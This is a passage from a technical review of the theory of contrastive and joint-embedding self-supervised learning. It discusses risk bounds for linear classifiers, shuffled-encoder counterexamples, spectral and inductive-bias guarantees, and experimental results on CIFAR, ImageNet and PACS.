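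Balestriero and LeCun found a strong empirical link between training loss and linear-probe accuracy. Across runs with different learning rates, training lengths and penalty weights, the rank correlation between the two was about 85% in absolute value. Dividing the loss by the penalty weight to the power 0.4 raised it to nearly 99%. Their highest reported linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 79%.

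If something is known about future tasks, equal variances are no longer the natural choice. *Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (2026) represents the downstream task's structure with a matrix H and derives (c/d)·H⁻¹, where c is a constant, as the covariance with the best worst case. This covariance is isotropic only if H is a multiple of the identity.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, also question whether SIGReg achieves its target. They optimised batches of 256 feature vectors in 64 dimensions while confining them to a subspace. SIGReg's test accepted all the batches confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. Using more random projections did not help the test detect the confinement, but using larger batches did.

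They also found that the alignment term conflicts with the isotropic Gaussian target. A photograph whose views all have features of length ρ contributes to the alignment term in proportion to ρ² times the disagreement between the directions of its views. The encoder can therefore lower the term by giving ambiguous photographs shorter features. Length then depends on direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. In trained LeJEPA encoders, features at a larger angle from their class centre did tend to be shorter.

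To test whether independence helps, Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on the distribution of lengths and on the distribution of directions. On ImageNet-100, a set of images in 100 classes, average linear-probe accuracy over three runs was as follows:

| Regularisation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.9% |
| Separate penalties, plus a penalty for dependence between length and direction | 80.0% |
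| Separate penalties only | 81.0% |

Enforcing the full Gaussian target more strictly improved on SIGReg, but dropping the independence requirement improved accuracy further. This is evidence against requiring independence, but much weaker evidence against requiring equal variances. Das and Chaudhari prove that if lengths and directions each have the required distribution, the average squared projection onto any direction is within 2/√d of 1, regardless of how length and direction depend on each other. For the 256 dimensions used here, the average is between 0.875 and 1.125.

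## From the two terms to the risk of a linear classifier

In Huang and colleagues' theorem, alignment determines the error rate, and the regularisation term only has to separate the class centres beyond a threshold. Zhao and colleagues combine both terms in one bound on the risk of the best linear classifier. This bound worsens gradually as alignment weakens or the class centres become less perpendicular.

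The classifier h is a matrix that turns a feature vector into K scores, without a bias. For an input x from class k, the target is the vector e_k, which has a 1 in position k and 0 everywhere else, and the square loss is |h·f(x) − e_k|². If the classifier picks the wrong class, that class's score is at least as high as the score for class k, which makes the loss at least 1/2. The error rate is therefore at most twice the average square loss.

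### Measuring the error from the class centre

Take a view x from class k. Going from h·f(x) to e_k by way of h·mu_k gives

|h·f(x) − e_k| ≤ |h|·|f(x) − mu_k| + |h·mu_k − e_k|,

where |h| is the largest factor by which h stretches a vector. The first part is small if features lie close to their class centre, and the second if h sends each centre to its own label. Lemma 3.1 averages this over all views and bounds the distances to the centres with the smooth-encoder argument:

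risk ≤ |h|·( c·√(K·sigma)·L_align^(1/4) + aug ) + Σ p_k·|e_k − h·mu_k|,

aug = 4(1 − sigma) + sigma·L·delta.

The sum runs over the classes, and sigma and delta describe how close the views of different photographs are to each other, as in the bound of Huang and colleagues. The constant aug also contains the encoder's Lipschitz constant L, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as depending only on sigma and delta.

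### Where the fourth root comes from

For unit-length features, a lemma in the appendix of Huang and colleagues gives

E|f(x) − mu_k| ≤ 2·sigma·epsilon + 4·R_epsilon/p_k + aug.

A larger epsilon raises the first term but lowers R_epsilon. With m equally likely transformations, R_epsilon is at most (m²/epsilon)·√L_align. The best epsilon is then proportional to L_align^(1/4), and the bound becomes

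E|f(x) − mu_k| ≤ 4√2·m·√(sigma/p_k)·L_align^(1/4) + aug.

The first term scales with L_align^(1/4), so L_align must fall sixteenfold to halve it. The "absolute constant" c in the lemma also depends on the number of transformations. With two transformations, ten balanced classes and sigma = 1, the factor in front of L_align^(1/4) is about 36. The average distance of unit vectors from their centre never exceeds 1, so in this case the bound is informative only if L_align is below about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

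Continuous transformations make the root worse, because R_epsilon is then much harder to bound for small epsilon. With n continuous settings, the same balancing gives the power 1/(4n + 4), which is an eighth root for one setting and a twentieth root for four. With four settings, L_align has to fall by a factor of about a million to halve the term.

### Distances and squared distances

Zhao and colleagues define the risk with the square loss, but their proof bounds the average of the distance |h·f(x) − e_k|, not of its square. A small average distance does not guarantee a small average squared distance. If the distance is 10 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, the average distance is 0.1 but the average squared distance is 1. For unit-length features the distance is at most |h| + 1, so multiplying the right-hand side of the lemma by |h| + 1 makes it valid for the square loss.

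There is also a more direct route, and it avoids the fourth root. Within each class the deviations f(x) − mu_k average to zero, so the cross terms cancel when one expands the square:

square loss = E|h·(f(x) − mu_y)|² + Σ p_k·|h·mu_k − e_k|²

≤ |h|²·V + Σ p_k·|h·mu_k − e_k|²,

where y is the class of x and V is the within-class spread. In the chain of five photographs from the overlap theory, V was 0.022. For ten such classes with perpendicular centres, the best classifier has a square loss of at most 0.0225 and hence an error rate of at most 4.5%.

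How strongly the risk depends on L_align then depends on the bound used for V. The eigenvalue λ of the weighted overlap graph gives V ≤ L_align/(2λ), which is proportional to L_align. When there are finitely many transformations, the second-moment bound of Huang and colleagues, balanced over epsilon as before, gives a cube root. The fourth root therefore comes from using R_epsilon as an intermediate step, which linear classifiers do not require.

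### A classifier that sends every centre to its label

To remove the last sum from the lemma, Zhao and colleagues choose h so that h·mu_k = e_k for every class. This is possible exactly when the centres are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If the centres are nearly dependent, h has to magnify small differences between them and |h| becomes large. Zhao and colleagues control it with the quantity

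gamma_reg = 1 − c_1·L_align^(1/4) − aug − c_2·max |mu_k·mu_l|,

where the maximum is over all pairs of different classes. Theorem 3.2 states that if the centres are linearly independent and gamma_reg is positive, then

risk ≤ (c/gamma_reg)·( L_align^(1/4) + aug ).

gamma_reg is 1 when every class occupies a single point and the centres are perpendicular. Its first three terms give a lower bound on the squared length of the centres. For unit-length features, 1 − |mu_k|² is the average of f(x)·(f(x) − mu_k), which cannot exceed the average distance from the centre. The last term allows for centres that are not perpendicular.

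The regularisation term influences the bound only through these dot products, and the theorem does not derive them from L_reg. Zhao and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' results on the separation of centres, then assume that gamma_reg is large enough. Those results are too loose to justify the assumption. They also bound the dot products only from above, but a strongly negative dot product lowers gamma_reg too.

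In the appendix, c_1 includes 1/√p_min, where p_min is the probability of the rarest class, and c_2 is K − 1. Even with perfect alignment and aug = 0, every pair of centres must therefore have a dot product below 1/(K − 1) in absolute value, which is 0.11 for ten classes and 0.01 for a hundred. Random directions in 128 dimensions typically have dot products of about 0.09, so a hundred random centres fail the condition, even though a matrix with a norm of roughly 9 sends each of them to its label.

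### Centres that sum to zero

The condition also fails for the arrangement that minimises InfoNCE when each class occupies a single point. The K centres are then as far apart as possible and form a simplex, in which every pair has cosine −1/(K − 1) and the centres sum to zero. With c_2 = K − 1, gamma_reg is 0.

No matrix h can map these centres to their labels, because the centres sum to zero, and so do their images under h, whereas the labels sum to a vector of ones. The best h maps mu_k to e_k with 1/K subtracted from every coordinate, which leaves a square loss of 1/K. For two opposite centres, the scores are 0.5 for the true class and −0.5 for the other. The classifier makes no errors, but its loss is 0.5, which guarantees nothing about the error rate. For ten classes, the loss is 0.1, which guarantees an error rate of at most 20%.

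A small change to the simplex shows that no proof can replace K − 1 with a constant that does not grow with the number of classes. The change gives all the centres a tiny common component in a new direction, and makes the features of different views vary along that direction by an amount that is also tiny but much larger than the common component. The centres are now linearly independent. To recover the missing 1/K, however, h would have to magnify the new direction so much that the variation between views would dominate the scores. The risk therefore stays near 1/K while L_align can be arbitrarily small. If c_2 were below K − 1, gamma_reg would stay positive, and the theorem would wrongly guarantee a risk close to zero.

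Adding a bias solves the problem because the missing part is 1/K for every class. The table compares the norm given by the theorem with the smallest norm that suffices. It uses ten classes, each concentrated at a single point, with the same cosine between every pair of centres.

| Cosine between centres | gamma_reg | Limit on the norm from the theorem | Smallest norm without bias | Smallest norm with bias |
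|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.111 (simplex) | 0 | none | impossible | 0.95 |
| −0.05 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.35 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.3 | −1.70 | none | 1.20 | 1.20 |

If the linear classifier has a bias, it needs the smallest norm when the centres form a simplex, so moving them further apart always helps. Without a bias, the best arrangement is perpendicular, and a regularisation term that pushes the centres further apart than that makes the guarantee worse. Positive cosines do little harm in either case, although gamma_reg weights them as heavily as negative ones. Jiao and colleagues avoid the problem both by aiming for perpendicular reference directions and by fitting their linear probe with a bias.

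### A guarantee for augmented images

The risk in Theorem 3.2 is an average over views, so the guarantee covers cropped and recoloured photographs but not necessarily the originals. Zhao and colleagues think this is why the choice of augmentation matters so much for transfer to other data. For example, if the training images are grey digits and the later task has red ones, random colouring during training brings the augmented data close to the new task's data.

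The average risk can be low even when the risk on a particular transformation is high. If a transformation has a probability of 1%, an average risk of 0.005 is compatible with a risk of 0.5 on images transformed that way, which is no better than guessing between two classes. The unmodified image may be such a rare case, because a random crop seldom returns the whole image.

Proposition 4.1 gives an extreme example. Inputs have two independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the label depends only on whether the first is positive. The augmentation multiplies the second coordinate by a random normal number. The encoder f(x) = x_1 + 0.1·x_2 has an L_align of only 0.02. If the multiplier is 0, the sign of f always gives the right label. If it is 1, which leaves the data unchanged, the error rate is 3.2%. If it is 10, the two coordinates count equally and the error rate is 25%. Reducing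 the 0.1 weight can make L_align arbitrarily small, but some larger multiplier still gives a 25% error rate.

The example proves that average alignment cannot guarantee alignment under every transformation, but it reveals little about how often the problem arises. A normal random number almost never reaches 10, and the required multiplier grows as L_align shrinks. The example's feature also has unbounded length, whereas features are assumed to be normalised in the rest of the paper.

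### Aligning the worst pair of views

Zhao and colleagues therefore replace the average over pairs of views with the maximum:

L_worst = E [ the largest |f(x') − f(x'')|² over all views x' and x'' of x ].

Theorem 5.1 uses this to limit how much the risk of a fixed classifier can differ between any two transformations. As printed, the limit is proportional to L_worst, but the proof needs its square root. If the target is 1 and a score moves from 0.5 to 0.49, the squared error changes by about 0.01, while the squared movement is only 0.0001. For unit-length features, the corrected statement is

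difference in risk ≤ 2·|h|·(|h| + 1)·√L_worst.

With |h| = 1 and L_worst = 0.0025, the risks differ by at most 0.2. This bound also covers the original images if each untouched photograph counts as one of its own views. The second part of the theorem gives a similar bound for a classifier trained under one transformation and tested under another, such as greyscale images for training and colour ones for testing. It limits how much the classifier's risk exceeds that of the best classifier for the test images.

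The maximum would also simplify Lemma 3.1. In the three steps from one dog to the other, one can replace epsilon with the largest feature distance among each photograph's own views. Averaging over pairs of photographs gives

E|f(x) − mu_y| ≤ 2·√L_worst + aug,

with no fourth root, no count of transformations and no class probabilities. For L_worst = 0.0025, the first term is 0.1.

Nobody can compute the maximum over infinitely many views, so the training method, ArCL, draws a few views of each photograph and uses the pair with the least similar features as the positive pair. The negatives stay as they were. Theorem 5.2 bounds the resulting error. Apart from terms that shrink with more photographs, the error is at most proportional to

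L·C·( log(2N/p)/(c_0·J) )^(1/n),

where N is the number of photographs, J the number of views drawn for each, p the permitted probability of failure, C the factor by which the transformation settings can change an image, and c_0 the lowest probability density of any setting.

The root again weakens the guarantee. The part in brackets, with its exponent, limits how far the worst setting can lie from one the method has drawn. For four settings spread uniformly over a ball of radius 1, with 50,000 photographs, four views each and p = 0.05, the limit is 2.06, which is more than the ball's diameter. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 700,000 views per photograph. If four views help in practice, it is not because they come close to the true maximum.

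### What worst-pair training changed

They helped in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and fitted new linear probes to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and altered versions of both. Worst-pair training processes more views than ordinary SimCLR, so the team added a control that draws four views and averages the similarity over all pairs.

| Test data | SimCLR | Average over four views | Worst pair of four views |
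|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 88.8% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10, greyscale | 88.6% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, randomly cropped | 86.3% | 86.3% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 53.1% | 53.2% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-100, randomly cropped | 48.1% | 48.8% | 50.2% |

Averaging more views gave most of the improvement on the original CIFAR-10 images, while choosing the worst pair gave most of it on the altered images and on CIFAR-100. With eight views, worst-pair training reached 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and 56.0% on CIFAR-100.

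Theorem 5.1 suggests that worst-pair training should reduce the differences in accuracy between transformations, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across the five altered versions of CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst accuracy was 2.7 points for SimCLR and 2.4 for worst-pair training. On CIFAR-100, the gap was 5.4 points for SimCLR and 4.8 for worst-pair training, but the averaging control had a gap of only 4.4. Accuracy rose by similar amounts on every version, which the theorem does not predict.

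The ImageNet experiments started from an encoder trained for 800 epochs with MoCo, another InfoNCE method, which keeps a large store of features to use as negatives. After 50 more epochs with three views per image, the results were as follows:

| Training in the last 50 epochs | ImageNet, linear probe | Nine smaller datasets, linear probe | Nine smaller datasets, whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
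| MoCo | 70.6% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| Average over three views | 71.4% | 72.8% | 84.1% |
| Worst pair of three views | 69.8% | 74.2% | 86.2% |

Averaging was better on ImageNet itself, and worst-pair training was better on the other datasets. One would expect this trade-off if worst-pair alignment helps with rare transformations but does somewhat worse on common ones. But it did not appear in every run. When Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch for 200 epochs, worst-pair training with four views improved both ImageNet accuracy, from 67.7% to 68.9%, and the average on the smaller datasets, from 70.7% to 72.4%.

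They also tested on images of a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 picture. During contrastive training, the digit always matched the picture's class, so an encoder could have relied on the digit alone. The probe then had to recognise the picture when digits and pictures were paired at random. With six views, worst-pair training reached 88.4% accuracy, against 85.8% for averaging and 85.6% for SimCLR.

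### Classes and domains outside the training data

Augmentation can imitate the difference between red and grey digits, but the augmentations used may not produce other changes, such as a move from photographs to sketches. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, study such changes in the 2019 model of Arora and colleagues, in which positives are drawn independently from a class. They measure the change by how far each class centre moves between the training and downstream data.

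Their printed bound has the wrong sign. For the hinge loss and features of length at most r, it subtracts 2·r·shift from the usual limit, where shift is the largest distance that any centre moves. A bigger change in the data would then improve the guarantee. The derivation produces a correction whose size is at most 2·r·shift but which can be positive or negative, so a safe bound has to add it:

Sup ≤ (Con − q)/(1 − q) + 2·r·shift.

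Even this covers less than the paper suggests, because the proof moves the centres but still draws the inputs from the training distribution. Suppose the training features of one class are (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, −0.98) in equal numbers, and those of the other are (−0.2, 0.98) and (−0.2, −0.98), also in equal numbers. The centres are (0.2, 0) and (−0.2, 0), and the mean classifier makes no errors. If the downstream features of the first class are (1, 0) in 60% of cases and (−1, 0) in 40%, and the second class mirrors them, the centres stay the same but the error rate rises to 40%. A valid bound therefore has to limit how far the whole distribution of features moves in each class. If W is the largest Mallows distance between the training and downstream features of any class, adding 4·r·W is enough.

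For a class absent from training, Alvandi and Rezaei find the weighted average of the training centres that is closest to the class's own centre. The penalty grows with the distance between the two. A class of foxes whose centre lies between those of dogs and cats would have a small penalty. But a class of wolves might have the same centre, and its penalty would then be equally small even though the mean classifier could not tell wolves from foxes. The contrastive loss in this model separates the training classes but does not guarantee that new classes lying between them will be separated from each other.

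Their experiments do suggest that the movement of centres is a useful warning sign. With an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier that kept the original class centres, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as 15 kinds of image corruption moved the centres further. More severe corruption could cause both effects, so this does not isolate the movement of the centres as the reason. The results on PACS, which contains seven kinds of object in four visual styles, are more mixed. The accuracies are for linear classifiers trained on self-supervised features:

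| Style | Movement of centres | Two-class accuracy | Seven-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 3.43 | 81.5% | 31.3% |
| Art paintings | 4.65 | 76.6% | 25.1% |
| Cartoons | 5.50 | 72.5% | 50.0% |
| Sketches | 7.72 | 66.4% | 26.0% |

Two-class accuracy falls steadily as the movement grows, but seven-class accuracy is highest for cartoons, which have the second-largest movement. The corrected bound is too large to be useful at these values. If features have length at most r, their centres are at most 2r apart, so a movement of 3.43 requires r to be at least 1.7. The added term is then at least 11.8 even for photographs, whereas a classifier that gives both classes the same score has a hinge loss of 1.

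No one yet knows how much of this looseness is avoidable. *Adv-SSL* (2024) proves a guarantee for the whole path from unlabelled training to a downstream task with few labels, but lists the minimax rate for unsupervised transfer as an open problem. That rate is the smallest worst-case error any method could achieve with a given amount of data.

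## The case that a small loss is not enough

A better proof cannot remove all the looseness in these guarantees. Saunshi and colleagues argue that a bound that depends only on the loss value, the augmentations and the number of feature dimensions cannot explain the success of contrastive learning. Their argument is strongest when views of different inputs never coincide, because for any encoder there is then another with no higher loss but with features that are almost useless for classification.

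### Shuffling features between inputs

Suppose there are N equally likely inputs in two classes of equal size, and each input can be identified from any of its views. N counts all possible inputs, not just those in the training set. The construction in Lemma 4.1 turns an arbitrary encoder into the useless one in three steps.

1. Replace the feature of each view with the average over all views of the same input. The contrastive loss is a convex function of the dot products, and the two views in a positive pair are independent once the input is fixed. By Jensen's inequality, the loss cannot rise.
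2. Shuffle the N resulting vectors among the inputs. The loss averages over all pairs of inputs with equal weight, so it stays exactly the same.
3. Compare the number of possible labellings with the number a linear classifier can produce. There are nearly 2^N ways to divide the inputs into two equal classes, but a linear classifier on d-dimensional features can produce only about N^d labellings. If d is small enough, almost every shuffle gives a labelling that no linear classifier comes close to.

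The error rate of the best linear classifier is then at least one half minus a term of order √(d·log N/N). With 128 dimensions, the proof gives an error rate of at least 38% for 50,000 inputs and at least 47% for a million.

The lemma applies at every value of the loss, not just at the minimum. A bound that rises with the loss must also hold for the shuffled encoder, so it cannot guarantee an error rate much below one half, even for an excellent encoder.

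The averaging step fails for normalised features, because the average of different unit vectors has length less than 1. Lemma 4.2 therefore shuffles individual views. It assumes that a program makes each view from an input and a random seed, which might specify the crop and the colour shift. The seeds have the same distribution for every input, and different seeds give different views. The new encoder gives each view the feature that the old encoder gave to another input's view with the same seed. All features still have length 1, and the loss is unchanged because a positive pair still receives the features of two views of one input. The classifier in the lemma uses each input's average feature, and the shuffle rearranges these averages, so the counting argument still applies.

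Neither lemma shows that training would produce a shuffled encoder. The network may be unable to represent it, and a limit on the Lipschitz constant may exclude it.

### Ten useful coordinates out of fifty

Saunshi and colleagues tested this on inputs with 50 coordinates, each 1 or −1. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten. The augmentation multiplies the other 40, which are irrelevant to the label, by a single random factor between 0 and 1. This preserves their signs, so each view still identifies its input.

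An encoder can apply some function to the first ten coordinates, or apply the same function to the signs of ten irrelevant ones. Scaling affects neither encoder, and their features have the same distribution, so their losses are equal. Only the features from the first ten coordinates contain any information about the label. The results for constructed and trained encoders were as follows:

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
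|---|---|---|
| Constructed, useful features | 4.939 | 100% |
| Constructed, useless features | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss and nearly perfect accuracy. It cannot compute the sign of a coordinate, so using any of the last 40 coordinates would move the two views in a positive pair apart. Minimising the loss therefore favours the first ten. A two-layer network can approximate the signs, which gives it more ways to lower the loss. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised the two-layer network's accuracy by 15 points but changed its loss by only 0.001, so the training method matters as well as the architecture.

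### Identifying pixels and halves of news articles

On CIFAR-10, Saunshi and colleagues compared a convolutional network (ResNet-18), a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. With the full set of SimCLR augmentations, the relation between loss and accuracy was similar for all three. It differed more between the architectures when the team left out random cropping and flipping.

They then replaced 16 pixels in every view with a code computed from the original image, so that no two images could share a view. The transformer and the Mixer reached much lower losses than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to guessing, while the ResNet still classified well. The team measured the losses on unseen images, so overfitting to the training set does not explain the difference. When Dufumier and colleagues attached random bits to photographs, SimCLR's accuracy collapsed. Removing the overlap between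 views is not enough to cause such a collapse, because the ResNet classified well without any overlap. It also matters whether the network uses the information that identifies each image.

Another experiment kept the ordinary augmentations but subtracted the average feature of the image's class before computing the loss, which removes much of what a linear classifier could use. The resulting features had a low contrastive loss and poor accuracy. Ordinary training would not produce this encoder, because the subtraction requires labels. But if a view determines its label, the encoder is still a function of the view, so it is a counterexample to any bound meant to hold for every such function.

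The team found similar failures on text from AG News, a collection of articles on four topics. A simple model that averages word vectors reached about 90% accuracy with every augmentation, despite a somewhat higher contrastive loss than the larger models. When each view omitted 30% of the words, a transformer reached a very low loss but could not separate the topics. Shuffling the remaining words helped, but the transformer was still less accurate than the simple model.

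When each view was half of an article, both the transformer and a recurrent network failed, but both did well once the full article could also be used as a view. Saunshi and colleagues found this surprising, because adding the full text makes views of different articles less likely to coincide. Also unexpectedly, the recurrent network with half-article views did almost as well as the simple model when features had two dimensions, but failed when they had 128.

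### Nearly separate views and the spectral guarantee

The spectral guarantee of HaoChen and colleagues divides by the eigenvalue λ_(d+1) of the view graph, where d is the number of feature dimensions. If no two inputs share a view, this eigenvalue is zero whenever d is smaller than the number of inputs, and the guarantee fails.

A little overlap does not help much. Let ω be the lowest error rate with which any classifier can identify the input behind a view. For equally likely inputs, Saunshi and colleagues prove that

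λ_(d+1) ≤ 2ω/(1 − d/N).

To see why, suppose we take a view and sample an input according to its probability of being the source given that view. The chance that the sampled input is not the true source equals the average of the N smallest eigenvalues and is at most 2ω. If this average is small, all but the largest of these eigenvalues must be small too.

Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images a view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. This suggests that ω is at most 0.5%. If d is much smaller than N, λ_(d+1) is then at most about 0.01. The term 4·alpha/λ_(d+1), where alpha is the error rate in predicting the label from a view, therefore exceeds one half when alpha exceeds 0.125%.

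For an encoder that does not quite minimise the loss, the guarantee adds a term proportional to the excess loss divided by the square of a gap between eigenvalues. This square is at most 0.0001, so even if the other factors are 1, the term is below one half only when the loss is within 0.00005 of its minimum.

### Eigenvalues for a restricted family of encoders

Saunshi and colleagues propose computing the eigenvalues only over functions that the encoder family can represent. They consider encoders of the form f(x) = W·φ(x), where φ is a fixed list of features and training chooses the matrix W. The smallest eigenvalue is then the minimum, over all functions w·φ(x), of half the function's mean squared difference across a positive pair divided by its mean square. A function that would separate the pieces of the graph no longer lowers the eigenvalues if it lies outside the family.

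Theorem 4.5 uses the spectral loss. For any d' up to d,

error rate ≤ 4·(2·mismatch + √fit)/λ_(d'+1) + 2d'·excess/( (1 − λ_(d'))·(λ_(d+1) − λ_(d'))² ).

The first term depends on a labelling that gives each view a label, and one may choose the labelling that makes the bound smallest. "Mismatch" is the probability that this label differs from the label of the view's input, and "fit" is the lowest mean squared error that a linear function of φ can achieve in predicting the labelling. "Excess" is the encoder's loss minus the lowest loss within the family, even if encoders outside the family do much better.

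In the example with 50 coordinates, let φ(x) = x. The first ten coordinates never change between views, so they contribute ten eigenvalues of 0. For the others, half the mean squared difference is 1/12 and the mean square is 1/3, so the remaining forty eigenvalues are 1/4. If the label is just the first coordinate, both mismatch and fit are 0, and setting d' = 10 gives

error rate ≤ 320·excess.

A linear encoder whose contrastive loss is within 0.0003 of the lowest a linear encoder can achieve has a downstream error of at most about 10%, even though different inputs never share a view. No bound that ignores the encoder family can guarantee this.

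However, the theorem does not explain the 99.5% in the table, because the label there depends on a weighted sum of ten coordinates. A linear function may have the right sign everywhere and still take values far from 1 and −1. If the label is the majority sign of nine coordinates, the first term alone is about 9. The restriction to linear encoders explains why the features retain the useful coordinates, but the step from squared error to classification error is too crude.

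### Clusters that an encoder cannot split

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, extend the idea to nonlinear encoders. They divide the views into m clusters, each within one class, and let α be the probability that a positive pair crosses between clusters. β measures how strongly the views in a cluster are connected for a given encoder family. It is a lower bound on the ratio that defines the graph eigenvalue λ in the overlap bounds, but only over functions w·f(x) with f in that family.

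If each class is one cluster and no positive pair crosses between classes, the argument used for λ gives

V ≤ L_align/(2β),

where V is the within-class spread. A class may fall into many disconnected pieces, which makes λ zero, while β stays well above zero because no encoder in the family can separate them.

HaoChen and Ma use L_align plus a penalty that pushes the features' second-moment matrix towards the identity. They assume that some encoder in the family maps every cluster to its own coordinate direction, that multiplying coordinates by constants never leads out of the family, and that the number of feature dimensions is exactly m. For a strong enough penalty, some linear classifier on the learned features then has a mean squared error of at most

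(alpha/β)·p_max/(p_min − alpha),

where p_max and p_min are the probabilities of the largest and smallest clusters. With ten equal clusters, an alpha of 0.1% and a β of 0.1, the limit is 0.0101, so the classifier makes at most about 2% errors. Extra dimensions are not harmless here. In a restricted family, they can bring in irrelevant features while useful ones remain missing.

A variant of the example has 50 coordinates, and each of the last 40 has its own scaling factor. A linear encoder with ten dimensions is enough to predict any one of the first ten coordinates without error. If the encoder can be any function, some minimisers of the loss are useless for this task unless the features have more than 2^49 dimensions, or about 563 trillion. One layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, needs 1,024 dimensions but can then predict any labelling based on the first ten coordinates.

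*InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations* (2023) places a similar restriction on the encoder family for InfoNCE. The proof takes an encoder that spreads its features almost evenly but splits a cluster, and changes one coordinate so that the cluster is no longer split. The changed encoder has a lower loss, so the original was not a minimiser. This argument requires the changed encoder to be in the family too. Without any restriction on the family, the conclusion would be false, because an encoder that scatters individual photographs can have a lower loss than one that maps each class to a point.

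### Adding the internal discrepancy

Wang and colleagues respond to the problem with a bound that holds without assumptions about the data or the encoder family. The bound adds their internal discrepancy, Disc, which is the average distance from the mean feature of an anchor's positives, m(x), to the centre of the anchor's class.

For InfoNCE with unit-length features and t = 1, the proof has three steps:

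1. Replace the positive's feature with m(x). By Jensen's inequality, this cannot raise the average loss.
2. Replace every negative's feature with the centre of its class. This cannot raise the average loss either.
3. Replace m(x) with the centre of the anchor's class. The slope of the loss with respect to the positive's feature has length at most 1, so this raises the average loss by at most Disc.

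The result is

Sup_M ≤ Con + Disc,

where Con is the contrastive loss and Sup_M is the mean classifier's loss when the correct class competes with M randomly drawn classes, which may include the correct class itself. At temperature t, the coefficient of Disc is 1/t, so it is 10 for t = 0.1.

Going from m(x) to the class centre by way of f(x) gives

Disc ≤ E|f(x) − f(x+)| + E|f(x) − mu_y| ≤ √L_align + √V,

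where x+ is the positive and mu_y the centre of the anchor's class. If both views in a positive pair always belong to the same class, √V alone is enough, because m(x) is then an average of features from that class. Even Disc itself can be much larger than necessary. In the earlier chain of five photographs it is 0.12, whereas replacing the positive with the class centre in the alignment part actually costs 0.020.

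Proposition 3 shows that the bound would be false without the extra term. In its counterexample, each class has its own perpendicular directions, and each direction has two inputs with opposite features, so every class centre is at the origin. All views of an input have the same feature. The mean classifier gives every class the same score, but the contrastive loss is almost minimal. Sup_M exceeds Con by about 0.38 with one negative and 0.99 with 256, while Disc is 1. Choosing a better linear classifier doesn't solve the problem, because without a bias it can classify at most one of two opposite features correctly. With ten classes and 256 negatives, however, the construction needs 128,000 dimensions to guarantee a loss within 0.01 of the minimum.

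Many earlier assumptions then become ways of limiting Disc. For unit-length features they give the following:

| Assumption | Limit on Disc |
|---|---|
| Positives are independent draws from the class | 0 |
| Views of an input have identical features | average distance from the class centre |
| (sigma, delta)-augmentation, Lipschitz constant L, all views of an input within epsilon | sigma²·(L·delta + 2·epsilon) + 2(1 − sigma²) |
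| No encoder in the family can split a class, with connection at least β | √L_align + √(L_align/β) |
| Every encoder in the family maps each class to one point | √L_align |
| Views in a positive pair differ in label with probability at most alpha | average distance from the class centre + 2·alpha |

The limit is 0.20 when sigma = 0.97 and L·delta and epsilon are both 0.03. Comparing the assumptions this way can also improve older results. A 1% label error adds only 0.02 here, compared with 0.4 in Zhang and colleagues' bound.

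### Trying to reduce the discrepancy without labels

The within-class spread depends on labels, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a penalty they call the relaxed k-means loss. It sums min(|f(x_i) − f(x_j)|, 0.5) over all pairs of inputs. Minimising it pulls together features less than 0.5 apart, while each pair farther apart adds a constant 0.5. Unlike ordinary k-means clustering, this does not require choosing a number of clusters.

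With different weights on the penalty, linear probes reached these accuracies, averaged over three runs:

| Weight | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.73% | 77.32% | 81.09% |
| 0.02 | 91.88% | 77.35% | 81.40% |
| 0.05 | 91.85% | 77.54% | 81.28% |
| 1 | 81.51% | 65.87% | – |

The best improvements are between 0.15 and 0.31 points. Wang and colleagues emphasise the improvement on ImageNet-100, but it could easily be noise, since the standard deviations there are 0.20 without the penalty and 0.23 at a weight of 0.02. Large weights clearly hurt. The paper suggests that the penalty also pulls together inputs with different meanings, especially early in training.

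If an encoder gives every photograph a direction perpendicular to all the others, every pair is 1.41 apart and the penalty exerts no pull. The shuffle in Lemma 4.2 only reassigns the same features to different inputs, so it doesn't change the penalty or any other regularisation term that depends only on the distribution of the features. No such term can therefore rule out shuffled encoders.

### Explaining success or restating it

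Disc reflects the shuffle because its definition uses the labels. But anyone who has the labels and the trained encoder can measure the accuracy directly. The inequality also holds for randomly assigned labels, for which Disc is typically large. By itself, the inequality therefore mostly restates the question of why training on views brings different members of a class together.

A large Disc also does not mean that an encoder is poor. In the earlier example of two classes on opposite halves of the sphere, a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly, but Disc is close to 1 if all views of an input coincide.

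The bound explains low downstream risk when something known before training keeps Disc small. Quantities such as sigma, delta and β, like Disc, depend on the labels, since they describe connections within classes, but they do not depend on which encoder training selects. Of these, β addresses the objection of Saunshi and colleagues most directly because it accounts for the architecture. It is hard to determine for a deep network, since it involves a minimum over every function the network can represent, but HaoChen and Ma devised a test for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the network could implement only a small number of clusters.

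## Whether views of different images overlap in practice

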